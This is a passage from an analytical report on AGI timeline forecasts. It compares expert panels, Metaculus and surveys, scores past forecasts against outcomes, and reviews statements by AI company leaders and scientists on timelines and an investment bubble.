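The experts' figures therefore imply a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those fifteen years, the overall median falls around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance reaches 40% three years earlier than the experts'.

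This multiplication is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate lists and may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, one expert gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 90% chance of coming by 2050. Another says 80% and 30%, and the last says 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 86%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The multiplication would be exact if ranking the experts by confidence in AGI and by how soon they expect it gave the same order, because the same person would then be the median of both lists. That is plausible as a rough pattern, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

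Asking separately whether AGI will arrive and when avoids a weakness of the AI Impacts surveys, in which people who had to name a year could not easily answer "never". But the two sources' dates still aren't comparable. LEAP's figure of about 2057 is ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047 for all tasks, even though LEAP's AGI need not do physical work, and almost sixty years earlier than the 2116 for all occupations in the same AI Impacts survey.

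Wave 8 also included a nearer milestone, the year in which a model will complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than experts did, but they expected AI to have less impact by 2040. The two forecasts are compatible because faster progress on software need not lead to a larger impact.

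### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute asked its panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose "rapid". When the institute published its first results in November 2025, it reported this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although panellists had not given that probability.

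Experts who disagree widely about the chance of rapid progress can still forecast the same vote share. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 30%, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 7% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 7%, or about 23%. Another expert puts the chance at only 5% and also expects 60% to choose "rapid" if it happens, but expects 21% to choose it if it doesn't. That gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 21%, which is also about 23%. Panellists are also asked for the "best match", so they can pick the nearest of three scenarios without believing that it has fully come true.

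A reader raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum within days. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal discussed it with the institute and published a detailed explanation. The institute then revised that post and the full report, where it now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Copies with the old wording are still online. The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on a future vote, but panellists estimated the chance that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a true probability.

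Good Judgment, the company through which LEAP recruited its superforecasters, made a milder complaint about Wave 5 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected to the word "bullish" for the superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, and thought the institute's blog post had dropped qualifications that were in the full report.

### What the panel expects AI companies to be worth

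The panel came closest to the question of a bubble in Wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, when it forecast the value per employee of the leading AI companies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that figure was then $14.2 million. The median expert expected it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030, a rise of less than 7% a year, and $32 million by the end of 2040. For 2026 the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. A fall to $13 million would be only 8%, so these figures don't show how likely panellists thought a crash was.

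Value per employee is also an awkward measure of price, because it rises when a company cuts staff. If a company cut 29% of its workforce and its value stayed the same, its value per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million. Some panellists expect very small workforces, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion.

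The panellists' written reasons are more informative about a bubble than their numerical forecasts. Some attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to bubble dynamics, while others argued that AI agents would let companies raise their revenue dramatically without hiring. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, but a panellist could have given that figure whether or not they thought the data centres would ever pay for themselves.

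### Forecasts for a slow and a rapid world

In its next waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked many questions twice, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, from May and June 2026. Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July, seems to be the latest with published results, which appear in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

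| Median expert's forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, against about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The Wave 1 figure of 23% is not suitable for weighting the two columns, because it is not the probability of the rapid scenario. Part of the gap between the columns probably comes from other differences between a world where AI advances rapidly by 2030 and one where it advances slowly, such as how much companies invest.

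In Wave 10, the institute also asked how much US chatbot users would need to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert estimated about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These figures estimate what AI is worth to its users, which can be far more than its makers are able to charge. In experiments in 2019, for example, people valued search engines at about $17,530 a year, though they pay nothing to use them.

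### The Metaculus forecast

Barnett (2020) opened Metaculus's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. Participants spread probability over dates up to the end of 2199 and can leave some for later dates. The site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that this prediction draws on everyone who forecasts on the site, and that Metaculus keeps it separate from the predictions of its selected professionals. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says the site scores people on accuracy, which encourages them to update their forecasts. However, a forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be checked until the question settles.

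A single AI system must meet four conditions to settle the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives the first as reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki lists the others as a robotics test and two benchmarks, MMLU for exam-style questions and APPS for programming. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds this definition too strict in one respect, because a system that could do most office work would fail if it could not control a robot. It also finds the definition too loose, because a system could pass but be unable to do most remote jobs, since it might not be able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

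| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | 25% and 75% points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away | |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 |

The Metaculus median moved earlier by decades in under five years, moved later by more than three years during 2025, and then returned almost to where it had been. FutureSearch found a similar pattern in the forecasts of several well-known people. Most moved later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The latest Metaculus median is seven months later than the one from early 2025, but the predicted wait has shortened from about five years to about four. Meanwhile, the number of forecasters grew from 1,499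 to about 1,900. Perhaps a fifth of current forecasters had not answered in early 2025, and the published median does not separate these newcomers from people who changed their minds.

The site's other AI forecasts aren't fully consistent with this one. On an easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was December 2026 in late 2024 and is now September 2027. The median forecast for the time from that system to the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. But different people answered each question, only 357 of them the one about superintelligence, and adding medians is unreliable. The robotics condition may also delay "general AI" until after software has become superintelligent. Only 35 people have forecast world economic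 growth five years after AGI, with a median of 7.4%.

By the second half of 2026 the Metaculus median was about 27 years earlier than the one implied by LEAP's experts. Definitions account for some of that gap, since Metaculus has no condition about cost and LEAP requires strong performance in every office occupation. But Metaculus also has a robotics condition, which ought to push its date later. Differences in who answers probably matter more. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and it cites two groups of successful forecasters who used roughly the same definition. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by the late 2040s. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had studied AI much more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains part of that difference, and the interest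 in AI that led the Samotsvety forecasters to study it may also explain part.

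## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

None of the median dates for AGI from these surveys and panels has arrived, so nobody can check them yet. But some shorter-term forecasts about AI models' test scores, AI companies' revenue and problems in mathematics can now be checked. They give some idea of how well the same kinds of people predict AI developments one to ten years ahead.

The Brier penalty grades a forecast as (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In 2022 a group of experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Their penalty is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A group of superforecasters said 2.3% and scored 0.95, while someone with no idea who said 50% would have scored 0.25. One question proves little,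 since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. A fair test needs many questions with unrelated outcomes, but the outcomes of AI questions are often related, because one better model can raise the scores on several tests at once.

When people forecast a quantity as a range, a scorer can check how often their ranges are right. If the forecasters are 80% sure of each range, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true value.

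### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 169-person tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

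| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam-style questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters expected the slower progress of the two. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were also more optimistic about green technology, but in that case their optimism was mistaken. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

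Individual participants were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions suited this rule because they were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median was not clearly more accurate than the rule.

AI Impacts' surveys also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found the 2016 respondents impressively accurate. They had put six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones, all before the respondents' median date. The respondents had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of being reached so early.

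That comparison is too harsh on the 2022 group. Their earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could have arrived early but not late. AI had also reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began, including winning at poker, which respondents expected in 2027. The five milestones that ChatGPT met are better evidence, because respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years and ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed.

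Alexander suspects that people say a milestone is a reasonable-sounding number of years away, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved later by three years. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. If Alexander is right, a group would look accurate when progress happened to match its usual estimate, and badly wrong when progress sped up.

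### One year of progress, forecast in advance

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the results. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. As a group, their timelines were far shorter than those of the conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts.

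| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
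| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected rapid progress did fairly well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a hacking test, partly because some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on it. Their forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high, and Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for the error.

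The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the two errors partly cancelled out. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's tests later gave o3 only 18.7%, so forecasters who extrapolated from 24% started too high.

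### LEAP's early misses

The LEAP panel's forecasts are more recent, but several already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

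A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the miss look smaller. The test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five correct answers, and the median forecast of 14% meant about two. The four best earlier models solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The score the median expert expected by the end of 2030 still came about five years early, though a test this small provides little evidence about the general rate of progress.

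Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm the next day that all the steps were valid.

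If the experts' 20% is spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, only about 5 percentage points fall before the proof. A forecast can be reasonable even if an event it gave a 5% chance happens. But the proof came earlier than expected, like the other surprises, and the AI Impacts respondents made a similar error. Their median date for AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022. A strict grader might not count that milestone as met yet, because Alpöge worked with the model, but LEAP's question allowed for substantial help.

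### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve as logistic. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where b sets how quickly success falls off. At t = h this gives 50%. It gives 80% when (t/h)<sup>b</sup> = 1/4, which is always a shorter task. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is more than five times the second, so a forecast for one of them can't be scored against a measurement of the other.

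In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. That forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the 196 days that METR (2026) had estimated in January from its full record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Almost all the progress that the median expert expected over nearly eight months had therefore happened within three weeks.

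In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on METR's newest figures, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR gave the best public models a 50% horizon of 27 hours, meaning they succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. If their success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, their 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, and the LEAP median would be too low. This conversion is rough because the November tasks are new and harder, and success may fall at a different rate on them.

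Some forecasts of time horizons have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Someone replying to tdo read one of its curves as an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, such as a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

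Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the AI Digest's forecasters, made errors in both directions within a year. In January 2026 her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She then called her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, METR's estimate is 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the AI Digest's forecasters also overreacted slightly to o3.

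Time horizon measurements are too uncertain to show whether a forecast was slightly wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in those times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Forecasters who extrapolate a constant doubling time also assume more regularity than the tasks have, because some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

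### Revenue, harm and public concern

The AI Digest's respondents made one of their worst errors on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Only 58% of those who gave 80% ranges included the true figure, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

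Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem to rise to 2%, but it barely moved. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public during 2025.

As a proxy for harm, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, about what a person would get by answering 50% every time. On weapons, many respondents doubted that AI could invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and these respondents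 were wrong not to expect that.

These ratings describe what a model might enable someone to do, so they can't show whether forecasters underestimate actual attacks or deaths. Forecasts of AI adoption are also unscored, because the AI Digest did not ask about adoption and LEAP's forecast for the share of working hours in which people use generative AI is for 2030.

### Whether accuracy favours early or late timelines

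AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were not clearly better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected it later, so their record gives little reason to trust their AGI dates more. Epoch AI compared the two groups on the benchmark questions. The early group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Its accuracy score averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the late group, where higher is better. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

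We can learn little from this comparison about people who expect AGI in 2080, because hardly any of them took part. Even in the "late" group, most expected HLMI within fifteen years. The 2022 tournament included a wider range of opinion. Its organisers found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, but they didn't compare accuracy with the dates forecasters gave for AGI.

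How accurately people forecast benchmark scores may also be the wrong test of their AGI timelines. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI cites them as an example of how people can expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Lifland's date is plausible if high scores lead quickly to AI that can do whole jobs, but Erdil could be right even if AI passes every test on schedule, because benchmarks may leave out most of what a job involves.

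Recent measurements give some support to Erdil's side of this argument. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR's November tests included jobs that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI separately found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes it easier for companies to train models.

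In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. He compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with 80% horizons that work out at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other benchmarks and METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% success. But OpenAI's 12 minutes is still about fifteen times shorter than Mythos Preview's measured 3 hours.

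The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with Erdil's view, because by the end of 2025 customers were paying far more for AI than even a group with early timelines had expected. But they may be paying for help with parts of jobs, which would be compatible with AGI arriving late. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

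## Public statements by company leaders and scientists

Most people get AI timelines from interviews, podcasts and essays rather than surveys. In the second half of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies gave dates between the end of that year and 2029. Well-known scientists outside those companies had mostly given ranges of five to twenty years. Each speaker chooses which event to forecast, so a date means little unless the event is also stated.

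| Person | Statement | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | August 2026 | AGI | end of 2026 |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two |
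| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2–3 years |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 5–20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 5–20 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | superhuman intelligence | 5–20 years |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at human level | about 10 years |
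| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | human-level AI | years, "if not a decade" |
| Gary Marcus | December 2025 | AGI | not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | none given | no date |

Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI several times. The journalist 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, recalls that Hassabis long put it at least five to ten years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he called AGI within five years very likely in April 2026, said three to five years in June, and told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three in October. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved from about June 2030 to about April 2029. He also sets a high bar for AGI, proposing to train an AI only on what scientists knew before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unaided.

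Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his timeline. In a 2011 blog post, he centred his forecast for human-level AI on 2028. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This definition is less demanding than Hassabis's, which may explain why Legg's date is earlier.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects "Powerful AI" if scaling laws, the regular gains in ability from more computing power, continue for "only a year or two longer". That points to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Amodei (2024) had defined the term in *Machines of Loving Grace* as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought then that it could come as early as 2026.

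Altman's position is less clear. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports the end-of-2026 date for AGI from a long interview released in August. Altman also talks about the "singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) in July 2026. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this places the singularity in the future, although his 2025 statement had placed it in the past.

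Some executives say that AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Huang had told investors a few weeks earlier that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is.

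Musk made his latest forecast at the World Economic Forum, after an earlier one for the end of 2025 had failed. Hinton told a conference that he used to expect AGI to take 30 to 50 years. Sutskever, Karpathy and Sutton spoke on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Sutton called large language models a dead end. But in earlier talks he had given human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, so someone can reject today's methods without expecting a long wait. LeCun also thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and left Meta to start a company that takes another approach.

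### What they say about a bubble

In August 2025 Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but in the same answer he called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. By September 2026 his worry had narrowed. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes him as sure that OpenAI would make profitable use of all the computing capacity it planned, but worried about "the world's compute buildout plans", by which he meant new cloud companies that promise huge amounts of capacity without the revenue or customers to support it.

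Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that AI was not overhyped, was not in a bubble and would bring good returns, "at least for Amazon". Amodei said in December 2025 that every AI company, including Anthropic, risked overextending itself, because nobody knew when the economic value would arrive and competition pushed them all to spend.

Several other remarks are about overbuilding or adoption rather than share prices. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the builders of railways and fibre-optic networks took on too much debt and that many failed when demand came late, although what they built proved valuable. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, spoke of an "industrial" bubble like that of 1990s biotechnology, in which investors lost money as a group but funded some life-saving drugs. Bill Gates compared AI to the internet boom and expected many investments to be dead ends.

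Satya Nadella of Microsoft said a telltale sign of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology companies and not about, say, a successful drug that AI had helped bring to market. This is a reasonable test of whether AI is being adopted but a poor test of whether shares are overpriced, because competition can pass most of the benefit to customers while shareholders lose money. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. That may be right for his company, but if every hyperscaler reasons this way, they will probably build too much capacity between them.

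Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all give short timelines and also warn about prices or spending. Hassabis said in January 2026 that parts of AI investment looked "bubble-like", and gave the example of start-ups that raise billions before they have a product. A short timeline and a bubble warning are compatible, because if AGI arrives within three years and a few companies take most of the profit, shares in the rest could be worth very little. LeCun's position is nearly the reverse. In November 2025 he said that plenty of useful products could still be built on today's models, and that the bubble was in the belief that those models would reach human-level intelligence.

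### Turning a quotation into a date

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the best-known historical collection of AI predictions for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, then reduced each timeline to a single year. Armstrong used the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and otherwise the midpoint of any range, rounded down. If someone had forecast only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjustment, because the collection held few forecasts of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

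Armstrong's midpoint rule can mislead because it may turn "in about 100 years" into 100 years and "within about 100 years" into 50, though the two speakers probably mean much the same. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* therefore records up to two dates for each person. The first is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year at which it implies that AI is more likely not to exist. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. The median is 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, while the midpoint rule gives 2030 for the same statements.

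Current statements are no easier to code. Legg's 65% gives only the first date, the end of 2027. Bengio gave his five to twenty years as a 95% confidence interval and Hinton called his "a reasonable bet", but the midpoint rule would treat them as the same kind of estimate and convert them to 2035 and 2037. The coder can turn Amodei's forecast into a date only by dropping his condition. For a bare year, the coder can at least follow AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which counts "2030" as a median in the middle of 2030.

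There is no convention for converting "soon" into a number of years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company opened the institute on the premise that AGI is close, and Altman did not give a date for AGI in his "eve" remark. A coder who records such remarks as "within three years" has made up the number. But leaving them out removes statements that mostly suggest early timelines. An analyst can do the calculation with and without these remarks to see how much the result changes.

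A careless search would also count one forecast three times, because 程, 澎湃新闻 and Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, all describe Hassabis's October interview. AI Impacts deleted such duplicates from the old collection. It also removed survey results that someone had entered as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. These changes, with some other corrections and additions, reduced the collection from 95 timelines to 65. Under the ten-year rule, all of Hassabis's 2026 forecasts would count as one.

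### What the historical predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions were often fifty years apart. They also tested two popular explanations for poor forecasts. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala were able to estimate the predictor's year of death for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of the expected death.

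AI Impacts used another test of whether people predict dates near the end of their own lives. If they did, older people would predict much shorter waits, and age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (r = −0.017). Neither test rules out a milder bias towards any date that the speaker might live to see.

The predictions better fit the other explanation, that people always expect human-level AI in about twenty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Today's company heads predict much shorter timelines, which could be proved wrong while they are still in their jobs.

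Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is best known for its mistaken finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The analysis seems to have used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly that it relied on an expert's intuition rather than on a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

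AI Impacts did find a difference between groups when it sorted people by field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still repeats the original claim as a reason for caution about timelines. The error does not affect the test of whether people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their lives, because that test never used the faulty column.

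### Do leaders name early dates to raise money?

Leaders of AI companies that lose money have an incentive to predict short timelines, because they have to keep raising more. To investors who want a 10% annual return, a payoff two years away is worth about five times as much as the same payoff nineteen years away. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* calls company heads "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines, and compares listening to them with asking tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe.

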